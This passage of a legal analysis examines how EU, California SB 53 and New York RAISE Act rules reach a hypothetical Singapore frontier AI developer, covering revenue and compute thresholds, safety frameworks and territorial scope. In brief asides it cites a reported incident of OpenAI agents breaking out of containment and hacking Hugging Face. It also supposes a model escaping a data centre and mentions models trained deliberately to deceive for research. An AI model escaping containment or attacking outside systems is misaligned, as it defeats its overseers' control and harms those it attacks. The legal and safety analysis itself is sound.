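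The Osaka firm would do better to settle who is responsible for the model before it sells anything in Spain. It could negotiate a licence that covers the EU, with the Singapore company accepting the role of provider, or use a different model in the Spanish version of the assistant. If it chose a model that the developer had already placed on the EU market, such as Hy3, and made no major changes to it, the firm would be responsible only for the system.

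## California duties that begin with training and those that begin with release

The Singapore company can avoid most EU duties by keeping its model, and every product built on it, out of the EU market. California's SB 53 has no market test. Whether the law covers the company depends first on how much computing the company uses for training, and only some of the law's duties begin at release.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

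The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), adds a chapter to the Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10. Section 22757.11 defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and neither this definition nor the definition of a frontier model mentions a country, an office, a server or a customer. The law firm Nelson Mullins applies the same training test in its compliance guide, *California SB 53*.

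Under the California statute, a company becomes a frontier developer when it initiates the training of a frontier model. Drawing up plans and reserving servers does not count as initiating training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, suggests an earlier starting point, describing a frontier developer as someone who has trained "or plans to train" a frontier model.

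It is less clear when the status ends. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trained one in 2025 still fits it in 2030, even if it has left the business. But if it has also deleted the model, most of the duties have nothing to apply to.

The definition of a frontier model is also in the past tense, covering a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose the Singapore company starts a 100-day run of 1.15 × 10^26 operations. After 30 days it has used about 3.5 × 10^25, so it doesn't yet have a frontier model, although it has been a frontier developer since the first day.

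### The safety framework

Under section 22757.12(a), a large frontier developer, one with group revenue above $500 million, must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, whether or not it deploys a model. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". So even if a company never releases its model, its framework must address the decision to give the model to its engineering staff. The statute does not define "extensively". A few testers looking for faults would probably not count, but a thousand engineers writing code with the model every day would.

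SB 53 sets few minimum standards for what the framework must contain. The developer describes its approach to each topic and chooses its own risk thresholds, but once it publishes the framework, it must follow it or risk a penalty. If the Singapore company writes that only 20 named people can access its unreleased weights, it must keep that promise at its Singapore data centre. The company must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

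The statute gives no grace period for the first framework, and the better reading is that it is due when training starts. Legislators deliberately included developers that have only begun to train, and including them would achieve little, apart from the whistleblower rules, if every duty waited for a finished model. A company could still argue that nothing is due until its run passes 10^26 operations, because the framework applies to its "frontier models" and it doesn't have one until then.

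A developer may redact the published version where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but not to comply with foreign law alone. If a contract with Singapore's defence ministry prevented the company from describing its security, the company would have to justify the redaction as protecting its trade secrets or cybersecurity. It would also have to explain the redaction as far as it could and keep the unredacted text for five years.

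### Summaries of risk from internal use

A large frontier developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models in-house. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. The office accepts them through the channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

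According to the committee analysis, legislators wanted duties that apply before release because the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment" and transparency reports cover only released models. An earlier version of the bill would have made some information about these risks public. Amendments in September 2025 replaced publication with confidential summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

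The provision requires a summary of "any" assessment but doesn't itself require the developer to carry one out. A company that made no assessment between January and March could say that it had nothing to send in April. But the company must describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and it must follow that framework. If the framework requires an assessment every six months, skipping one is a breach. If it requires assessments only "as appropriate", the state will have trouble showing that a summary is missing.

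SB 53 doesn't define internal use either. The term most naturally means any use other than deployment, in which case the users' location doesn't matter. The company's summaries would then cover use by engineers in Singapore as well as by any in San Francisco.

### What counts as deployment

The remaining major duty, the transparency report, depends on deployment. A developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition does not require a minimum number of users or a public release. Licensing the model confidentially to a single firm in Osaka is a deployment, and so is uploading the weights to a public repository.

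The definition doesn't mention a place. If the Singapore company offers its model only in Seoul, in Korean and to Korean companies, it has still made the model available to third parties. Read literally, the law requires it to publish a report on its website before or when the first customer gets access.

Every frontier developer's report must include seven items: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. The statute requires the risk summaries only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes them as part of every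 frontier developer's report. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains the required information.

A report is due for each "new" frontier model and each substantially modified version of an existing one. The statute doesn't specify whether a model still counts as new if staff have used it for two years before its release. It probably does, because the report includes a release date and is meant to inform outsiders, to whom the model is new.

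The exception for outside testers applies whenever a developer shares a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, so it also covers contractors who rate the model's answers. Three situations are harder:

- **A customer preview.** Twenty companies use an early version in their ordinary work and send in comments. The developer learns something, but if the customers are mainly there to get work done, evaluation is hardly the primary purpose.
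- **A university.** Researchers who study whether the model deceives its users are evaluating it. Chemists who use it to plan experiments are not, even if they promise to report any faults.
- **Work on a successor.** A contractor uses the model to write code for the next one. The exception refers to developing "the" frontier model, meaning the one the developer shares, so on a strict reading it doesn't apply.

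It is also unclear whether giving a sister company access to a model counts as deployment, because the statute doesn't define "third party". The revenue test expressly includes a developer's affiliates, but the definition of "deploy" doesn't mention them. This suggests that an affiliate, as a separate legal person, could be a third party. One could also argue that because the revenue test treats the corporate group as a unit, use within the group should count as internal. A large developer has something to disclose either way, since use that isn't deployment belongs in its internal-use assessments.

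SB 53 is narrower than the EU rules for models that run in the background. The European Commission could treat the payroll company's overnight calculations for French customers as placing its model on the market. California's definition depends on whether customers can use the model, and people who only receive its results probably can't. In that case, the company would not owe a transparency report, although its internal-use summaries would have to cover the calculations if it is a large developer. Customers who type questions into a chatbot are clearly using the model, even though they never obtain a copy.

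### False or misleading statements

The ban on false statements applies once a person is a frontier developer, regardless of training milestones or release. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large frontier developer also may not make such statements about whether it follows its framework. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

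These rules can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used. Suppose the Singapore company tells investors that its new internal model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, although its own tests found that it can. The ban covers that claim whether it is made in San Francisco or Seoul, because the provision doesn't limit the audience or the place. A company can reduce the risk of breaking the ban by making fewer claims, but a large one can't stay silent because it has to publish a framework.

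### No exclusion for research or pre-release work

SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU exclusions for scientific research and pre-market development. Under section 22757.11, a university or public laboratory that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would be a frontier developer regardless of its purpose, and so would a company that trained such a model only to publish a paper about it.

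The statute's limits exclude some research models. A foundation model must be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a very large model that only predicts the shapes of proteins is not covered. Most experimental models also fall far below the state's compute threshold. The billion-parameter model that the Paris engineers trained to deceive used less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount.

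A retrained copy of the company's largest model is different because the statute counts the computing power used for the original training run as well as for later modifications. If the original took 1.15 × 10^26 operations, the deceptive copy is a frontier model from the start. Under the EU Act, the company could argue that a copy built specially for science qualifies for the research exclusion. It has no such argument in California, and its framework has to cover the copy. If the company keeps the copy in-house, or shares it only with outside researchers who evaluate it, it has not deployed the copy and does not have to publish a transparency report.

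### What smaller developers risk

The table sorts these duties by trigger. Incident reports and employee protections have triggers of their own.

| Duty | Who has it | What triggers it | Needs a release? | Civil penalty in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | Starting to train | No | Yes |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | An assessment of that risk | No | Yes |
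| Publish the basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Deployment | Yes | Large developers only |
| Add risk summaries to that report | Large frontier developers | Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Making a statement | No | Large developers only |
| Make no false statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Making a statement | No | Yes |

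The law firm Mayer Brown reads the penalty clause the same way in *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Smaller developers must publish the transparency report even though the act sets no fine for them if they don't. Section 5 of the act preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". California's Unfair Competition Law, an older statute, lets the Attorney General sue over unlawful business practices and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and court orders to stop. The Attorney General could argue that failing to publish the report is such a practice. The developer would answer that legislators chose to fine only large companies and that a general statute shouldn't undo that choice. That answer is reasonable against a fine but less convincing against an order to publish a one-page report.

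The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold for large developers.

### Does silence on territory mean the whole world?

One view is that the California Legislature regulated every developer that meets the definitions, wherever it is located. The other is that a court should require a connection with California, even though the text does not.

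The wording favours the first view. An earlier California law shows that legislators know how to write a territorial limit. It requires developers to document the training data for generative AI systems they make publicly available "to Californians", according to the official digest printed with SB 53. SB 53 has no similar phrase. Its definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths and damage wherever they occur, and a court must construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. A model that escapes from a data centre in Singapore could harm people in Los Angeles as easily as one that escapes in San Jose.

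The legislative record gives the first view some further support. The committee analysis includes R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among its examples of frontier models, though it uses that term loosely there to mean the most advanced general-purpose AI. It also quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a revenue threshold would miss risky small developers, "as demonstrated by the Chinese company DeepSeek". The complaint would have made little sense if everyone assumed that the bill didn't cover Chinese companies. But people in California could use DeepSeek's models, so the letter is poor evidence about a model that nobody there can use.

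The second view starts from California courts' presumption that the Legislature did not mean a statute to govern events outside the state. The state's Supreme Court explained in *Diamond Multimedia* (1999) that the presumption gives way if a wider intention is clearly expressed or can reasonably be inferred from a law's language, purpose, subject matter or history. A law that doesn't mention events outside California may therefore still cover them, but the state would have to show that the Legislature intended it to. In *Diamond Multimedia*, investors from other states could sue a Californian company because the alleged manipulation of its share price had taken place in California.

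In the Singapore company's case, everything SB 53 regulates happens abroad, because the company trains the model, uses it and writes its website in Singapore. California could argue that a failure to send a summary happens in California, since summaries are due at an office there. That argument is too broad, because it would let any state regulate anyone in the world by requiring them to send it a document.

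Other details suggest that legislators were thinking mainly of American companies. The redaction clause protects US national security and compliance with US laws, but doesn't mention other countries' security or laws. The bill's history also makes it unlikely that legislators made a considered decision about foreign developers. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the last amendments came on 5 September and both houses had finished voting by 13 September. The committee analysis of those amendments describes who will have to comply entirely in terms of computing and revenue.

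No provision of the act requires a model to be available in California, but outside readers have sometimes assumed a geographic limit. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *California Focuses on Large AI Models*, describes the act as covering models "made available to users in California". That condition would leave the rules on internal use with almost nothing to cover, because a model in internal use isn't available to outside users anywhere. In a letter against SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor, a coalition that included the software industry group SIIA (2024) warned of dangerous models developed "in territories beyond California's control". The coalition may have meant practical control rather than legal reach, and its letter concerned a different bill.

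Governor Newsom's signing statement has also attracted attention because it mentions AI policies "beyond our borders". That phrase is weak evidence of which companies SB 53 covers because, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports, Newsom was presenting the law as a blueprint for other states.

The US Constitution gives courts another reason for caution. It lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and courts infer that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills risk violating this limit because they impose large costs far beyond the state for little local benefit. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has an interest in the answer. The US Supreme Court took a more permissive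 approach in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise most of the pigs. But that ban concerned pork sold in California, and SB 53 would lack that link if the state applied it to a model that nobody there can buy.

The first view better describes what the definitions cover. But if the Singapore company has no staff, customers or servers in California, a judge would probably follow the second view, apply the presumption and hold that the law does not reach the company. Whether the court would have jurisdiction over the company is a separate question.

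The prediction changes if the company already does business in California. Suppose it sells one frontier model there and keeps a stronger one in Singapore. The framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception for those kept abroad, and the internal-use provision is just as broad. The company's Californian business also gives the state a real interest in how it manages catastrophic risk, and the internal model may be the riskier of the two. The company could argue that the presumption applies to each model separately, but it should assume that both duties cover the model it has never sold.

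### Guidance and proposals in 2026

As of December 2026, neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have published guidance on foreign developers, and there appears to have been no public enforcement action against one under SB 53. The best-known official decision about the law's coverage concerned OpenAI, a San Francisco company, and did not address territorial reach. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, the state found that the event did not meet the reporting threshold.

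The state might not learn about a breach abroad. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. All of these are less likely to reveal a breach involving an unreleased model in Singapore. The state also can't turn to a local intermediary. SB 53 places duties only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power. A Californian cloud company that rents servers to the Singapore developer has no duties under SB 53, and the developer doesn't need a local representative like the one the EU requires.

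*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice. State agencies have little power to make that choice. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt rules that accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of California's, but it can't change the definition of a frontier developer. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The department must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a definition covers a given company. They usually can't if a foreign developer releases neither its model nor its compute figures.

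Stricter rules may come first. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). Legislators could use a new bill to specify which foreign developers they mean to cover. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a clause adopted in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

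## Measuring a foreign developer against California's revenue threshold

Only large frontier developers have the two SB 53 duties that matter most for an unsold model, the safety framework and the summaries of risk from internal use. Under section 22757.11(j), a frontier developer is large if, "together with its affiliates", it had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Once the Singapore company starts training a frontier model, its duties under SB 53 therefore depend largely on its revenue and that of its affiliates.

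### What counts as revenue

The California Legislature left "gross revenues" undefined. The term ordinarily means what a company takes in from its business before subtracting costs, so a laboratory that loses $2 billion a year can still exceed the threshold. Money from investors or lenders isn't revenue. Interest is less clear. A laboratory with $13 billion in the bank at 4% earns $520 million a year in interest. Most companies list interest separately from revenue, and a court would probably do the same, but the state could argue that the word "gross" brings interest in.

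Sales through another company can also be hard to count. Suppose a cloud company hosts the Singapore company's model, charges customers $100 million and passes $30 million on to the developer. Under common accounting rules, how much revenue the developer counts depends on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. Here that is probably the cloud company, so the developer would count only $30 million.

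Sales within a corporate group can determine whether a developer exceeds the revenue threshold. Suppose a laboratory earns $300 million, all of it from its parent, and the parent earns $450 million from outside customers. Adding the two gives $750 million, but consolidated accounts, which leave out sales between members of a group, would show $450 million. Consolidation seems the better method because the statute refers to what the companies "collectively" had, and together they took in only $450 million.

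### Revenue from outside California and outside AI

The test includes revenue from any country and any type of business. Revenue from payroll software sold in Jakarta counts, and so does revenue from fertilizer that a sister company sells in Brazil.

A foreign developer might ask a court to count only revenue from California, relying on the presumption that a state's law doesn't apply to events outside the state. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mentions this presumption in connection with SB 53. The developer would argue that, for example, fertilizer sales in Brazil shouldn't subject it to California's heaviest duties.

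The presumption only weakly supports this reading, because it concerns the events a law regulates, and counting Brazilian sales to measure a company's size doesn't regulate those sales. Counting only California revenue would also exempt nearly every developer. California has about 12% of the US population, so a company whose US sales were distributed by population would need more than $4 billion in US sales to earn $500 million in the state. Section 22757.14 also directs the Department of Technology, in its yearly review of the definitions, to aim this one at "well-resourced" developers, and revenue from Brazil adds to a developer's resources just as revenue from California does.

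Drafters can limit a revenue test to local revenue when they want to. New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, for example, puts its strictest duties on firms with at least $20 million a year from New York operations and either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue "regardless of location", according to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 (2023 Amendment) Full Compliance Gap Assessment Workbook* (2026). That is another state's rule, so it is only a comparison. A company with no Californian ties has a much better argument that SB 53 doesn't reach it at all than that only its Californian revenue counts.

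### Affiliates and control

An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through any number of intermediaries. This includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies.

SB 53 doesn't define control. The obvious source for a definition is California's Corporations Code, which defines affiliates in almost the same words. Section 160 of the code defines control for most purposes as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies, but for a few provisions it requires more than half of the votes. A court that borrowed the general definition would look at who runs the laboratory, so a 40% owner that appoints the chief executive and sets the budget could count as controlling it.

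The table applies the test to four frontier developers.

| Structure | Revenue that counts | Large? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory earning $430 million, majority-owned, in a group earning $2 billion in total | $2 billion | Yes |
| Independent laboratory with no sales, $6 billion from investors and a $2 billion compute budget | None | No |
| State-funded institute with a $560 million grant and $40 million from paid research | $40 million, $600 million or far more | Unsettled |
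| Joint venture earning $200 million, with three equal owners that each earn $3 billion | $200 million, unless an owner controls it | Probably not |

The laboratory's $430 million in revenue is below the threshold, but counting its parent's revenue makes it a large developer even if the rest of the group has nothing to do with AI.

The independent laboratory isn't a large developer, however much it spends, and won't become one while it sells nothing and stays independent. An investor with a fifth of the shares and one board seat ordinarily doesn't control the laboratory, so the investor's revenue isn't counted with the laboratory's. If a rich technology company bought the right to appoint most of the board, that company's revenue would count.

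The institute is the hardest case. Non-profit bodies often record grants as revenue, which would bring its total to $600 million, but a court could also read "revenues" as money earned from customers. If the government controls both the institute and an oil company, the two are under common control, and the oil company's revenue alone would make the institute a large developer. The institute could reply that a government isn't a "person", as US courts often presume. But the oil company probably is a person, and the definition doesn't require the entity that controls both to be one.

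The institute must also be a "person" to count as a developer, and SB 53 doesn't define that term. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists companies, corporations and other bodies as persons, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization". A laboratory inside a foreign ministry therefore seems to be outside New York's law. A state-owned company is less clear, because the list includes companies without mentioning who owns them.

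In the joint venture, a veto probably does not give an owner control, because it lets the owner block decisions but not direct policy. However, New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If the three owners have agreed to vote together, New York could argue that the group controls the venture and that all $9 billion of the owners' revenue counts. California's law lacks that wording, so the state would need another basis for reaching the same result.

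Owners could arrange their shares to keep a developer under the revenue threshold. An early State Senate print of New York's bill would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities where affiliated companies had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably. SB 53 has no such rule, although a court would still ask who actually makes the decisions.

### Calendar years and exchange rates

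A company that earns $490 million in 2027 and $6 billion in 2028 doesn't become large until 1 January 2029. A developer whose revenue falls below the threshold likewise stops being large the following January.

An acquisition can end the delay early. The definition of an affiliate is in the present tense, so the natural reading counts the previous year's revenue of every company now in the group. If a group that earned $2 billion in 2027 buys a small frontier developer in July 2028, the developer becomes large on the day of the purchase. The developer could argue that only companies affiliated with it during 2027 should count, but that would give the new owner several months without duties for no obvious reason.

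Without a grace period, a company whose revenue for the year passed $500 million in November becomes a large developer on 1 January, probably before its accountants have closed the December books. It should therefore have drafted its framework in the autumn. Companies whose financial year ends in March have to calculate their calendar-year revenue from quarterly or monthly figures.

The threshold is in dollars, and the statute has no rule for converting other currencies. At 6.73 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate in September 2026, $500 million is 3.36 billion yuan. Revenue of 3.5 billion yuan is $520 million at that rate, but $486 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, close to the rate in early 2025. The average rate for the year being measured is the most defensible choice, because the company earns its revenue throughout the year and accountants commonly convert income that way. A company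 near the threshold should choose a method before it knows the result.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, far exceeds the threshold. It reported revenue of 996 billion yuan, about $137 billion, for the year to March 2025, which is more than 250 times the threshold. Its financial year doesn't match the calendar year, but with revenue that high, the mismatch can't affect the result. It is uncertain whether Alibaba is a frontier developer, since it doesn't appear to have published the training compute of its largest models.

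Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is much closer to the threshold. Its published figures are for annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year and is a poor guide to what the company earned in the last one. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reported that this figure passed $300 million in mid-June 2026. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it passed $1 billion in August, after the release of Kimi K3, and that Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year.

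Moonshot first reached an annual revenue rate of $300 million in June 2026, so it almost certainly earned less than $500 million in 2025. It is therefore not a large developer in 2026 based on its own revenue, although it was raising money in September at a valuation of $50 billion.

Moonshot will probably meet California's revenue threshold in 2027, based on its estimated 2026 revenue. If its annualized revenue averaged $150 million until mid-June, then rose linearly to $1 billion in mid-August and from there to $2 billion at the end of December, Moonshot would earn about $740 million in 2026. If sales instead stayed level after mid-August, the total would be about $550 million, close enough to the threshold for accounting choices to matter. One such choice is how to count revenue shared with cloud companies, since 杨 also mentions talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a 30% revenue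 share.

Moonshot also shows why control needs a definition. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company, a stake that later funding rounds have probably diluted. If the stake came with control, Alibaba's revenue would count toward the threshold, and Moonshot would already have been over it when SB 53 took effect. A minority stake doesn't normally give an investor control, but outsiders can't see every term of a private investment.

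The revenue threshold matters only if Moonshot has started training a frontier model. Moonshot described its 2025 model, Kimi K2, as having 32 billion active parameters and training on 15.5 trillion tokens. That implies about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the state compute threshold. No compute figure for K3 appears to be public.

### New York's test and the one it replaced

New York's revenue test has the same wording as California's. It first applies to 2026 revenue, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that day, and the Department of Financial Services has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If Moonshot earned $740 million in 2026, it would exceed both states' revenue thresholds on 1 January 2027, though New York's law also requires a link between the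 model and the state.

New York's law gives regulators some help in identifying affiliates, which California's does not. A privately held developer must list in its disclosure statement everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. But only developers that accept they are large will file a statement. New York's new office may also be able to make rules clarifying what counts as control or how to convert currency, without waiting for legislators.

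The law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 measured spending on training. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a large developer under that version was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. A distilled model counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. (Cooley applies the $5 million figure to the test for large developers, as the early print did.) The early print priced compute at average published US cloud rates, so owning chips or using subsidised electricity wouldn't have lowered a foreign developer's reported cost.

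The independent laboratory with no revenue would have counted as large under that test. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a big training run. At that speed, 1.15 × 10^26 operations take about 80 million chip-hours, which cost $160 million at $2 an hour.

The old test had its own flaw. The old definition of a frontier model also required a cost above $100 million, and compute keeps getting cheaper. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost $80 million, and the model would have fallen outside the law without becoming any less capable. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Hochul negotiated the revenue threshold to match California's, so this flaw doesn't seem to be why New York changed the test.

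### Revenue as a sign of danger

Revenue gives some indication of how many people use a company's products, but almost no indication of the risk from a model that nobody outside the company uses. The independent laboratory, which has money but no customers, could hold the most capable model in the world and run it every day on its own research, and SB 53 would not require it to produce a framework or a summary of the risks.

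The revenue threshold mainly helps developers whose compute comes from someone else, such as a university with donated chips, and laboratories funded by investors. In its findings, the Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though it conceded that these companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for more legislation. But the compute threshold already excludes most small companies, and a developer that can pay $160 million for one training run can afford to write a safety plan.

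A better argument for the revenue threshold is that revenue is easier to check than compute. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and a developer usually knows before it starts a training run whether its revenue passed $500 million the previous year. Revenue is harder to check for private foreign companies, whose figures reach the public through investors and the press, as Moonshot's did. The state also still has to check compute, because a company's revenue matters only if it is a frontier developer.

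The objection to using revenue is the stronger argument when a model is never sold. Revenue works tolerably well as a measure when the developer belongs to a large group like Alibaba, but it fails for a rich independent laboratory. Legislators could close that gap by treating a developer as large if it passes either the revenue threshold or a threshold for spending on compute, adjusted as prices fall. They would then have to decide how to treat a university that uses donated chips.

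## Applying New York's limit to models developed, deployed or operating in the state

The RAISE Act's current text, enacted in March 2026 as chapter 96 of that year's laws, has a territorial limit that California's SB 53 lacks. Section 1425, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), excludes any frontier model that is not "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" within the state. A foreign developer can therefore exceed both states' compute and revenue thresholds and still have no obligations under the New York law.

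Suppose the Singapore company trains its model in Singapore, keeps the weights there and lets only its Singapore staff use it. Nobody has developed any part of the model in New York, nobody outside the company can use it in the state, and it doesn't run on any machine there. The Act therefore doesn't apply to the model, however dangerous it is or however large the company. The company can rely on the Act's text for this, whereas in California it would have to rely on a presumption about what legislators meant.

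A model meets this limit if it is developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. The limit depends on the model's link to the state, not on the company's other business there. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* addresses its advice to developers that "do business in New York", but a company with no sales there can be covered because its researchers work in the state, and a company that sells only payroll software there can be outside the law.

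### What the definition of "deploy" settles

The Act defines "deploy", in the same words as California's law, but not "develop" or "operate". The natural reading is that a model is deployed where the third party gets access to it, so a model offered to a Manhattan bank is deployed in New York even if it runs in Singapore.

The clause doesn't specify who must do the deploying. If the Osaka firm builds its assistant on the Singapore company's model and sells it to a hotel in Buffalo, somebody has made the model available to a third party in New York. The Singapore company could reply that only a developer's own decision counts as deployment, since the Act uses the word to set when a developer must publish a transparency report. That argument is fair, but the scope clause is in the passive and doesn't mention the developer. The Act also doesn't let a developer avoid its requirements by forbidding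 sales in the state, whereas the European Commission's guidelines allow this for the Union.

Five other cases are harder: a New York research team that writes code for a foreign training run, data labelled in the state, an employee in Manhattan who uses a model hosted in Singapore, a New York evaluator with temporary access to a model, and weights stored on a New York server. None of these is ordinarily deployment under the Act's definition, because the company's own staff are not third parties, labellers and evaluators fall within the exception for developing or evaluating a model, and a firm that only stores the weights has no access to the model for its own use. Whether the Act applies then depends on the meaning of "developed" and "operating", which it does not define.

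### Code and data from New York

On a narrow reading, developing a model means training it, because the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains one. Development would then happen where the training chips are located, so writing code in Manhattan for a training run in Singapore wouldn't count as developing a model in New York.

The broader reading of "developed" is better. People who write a model's training code are developing it in the ordinary sense of the word, and legislators who wanted to cover only training could have written "trained" in the scope clause, as they did in the definitions. If five researchers in New York write the reinforcement learning code for the Singapore run, the company is probably developing the model partly in New York.

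The Act does not say how much of the work on a model must be done in New York for the model to count as developed there. A court might ignore a visiting engineer who corrects one line of code, but the law needs a more general limit because developers everywhere use open-source tools with contributors in New York. A workable, though unofficial, test is whether someone did the New York work for that particular model or training programme. Code written there for the training run would count, but a public software library that the company downloaded would not.

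The same test works for data. If the company hires 40 people in Queens to rate its model's answers and trains the model on their ratings, they are helping to develop it. The company would struggle to deny this, since it argues that giving them access wasn't deployment because the access was for "developing" the model. A dataset that a New York firm labelled years ago and sells to anyone is a much weaker link to the state.

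A link to New York based on development may be permanent. If the New York team moves to Singapore in 2028, the company will still have developed the team's 2027 model partly in New York. A later version fine-tuned entirely in Singapore probably keeps the link because, under the Act, the modified model's compute includes the original training run. "Operating" describes something happening now, so a link based on operation should end when the model stops operating in the state.

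### Remote use, evaluation and storage

If an employee in Manhattan types instructions into an agent and reads the results there, but the model runs entirely in Singapore, the company can argue that the model operates in Singapore. Elsewhere the Act refers to the "use" of models, including internal use, so legislators could have written "used in New York" if they had meant that.

The state's best reply comes from section 1428, the registration provision, whose test is whether a developer operates a model "in whole or in part" in New York. A company arguably does so if its employee directs a model from Manhattan. That reading also fits Morrison Foerster's paraphrase of the scope clause, "developed, deployed, or operated", better than it fits the clause's own word, "operating". The state's case is stronger if the agent opens files and runs commands on the employee's computer, because some of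 the model's work then takes effect on a machine in New York. If the employee only asks the model questions, the company has a slightly better argument on the wording, but a cautious company would either treat the model as covered or block access from the New York office.

New York courts presume that state statutes don't govern conduct abroad, as the state's highest court did with an antitrust law in *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012). The presumption helps the company only modestly, because legislators addressed the law's territorial reach and chose the words "in part".

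Hiring an outside evaluator in New York could also bring a foreign model within the Act. The exception for evaluation is part of the definition of "deploy" and doesn't extend to "operating". If the company sends a copy of its model to an evaluator who runs it for two weeks on a server in Brooklyn, the model is operating in New York for those two weeks. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted to discourage foreign developers from hiring New York evaluators, since the Act calls for large developers to explain how they use outside assessors. A court could therefore extend the exception, but it would have to add words to the scope clause. If the evaluator only sends questions to the model in Singapore, the arguments are the same as for the employee. Testing alone probably isn't development, because the exception lists "developing" and "evaluating" separately, but that changes if the company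 trains the model on the evaluator's results.

Stored weights are the easiest of the five cases. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so legislators recognised storage as a separate activity, but they left it out of the scope clause. New York has a reason to care about weights stored there, since they could be stolen, but storing them doesn't mean the model is operating in the state. That changes if someone loads the weights and runs the model there. A company with a backup in New York should therefore check whether its system automatically starts answering requests from there when the Singapore servers fail.

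The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, and a rule on remote use would be valuable. The office could interpret "operating", but it couldn't extend the Act to models that are only stored in New York.

### Registration and the other duties

Once a model is in scope, most of the developer's duties match California's.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
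| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly |
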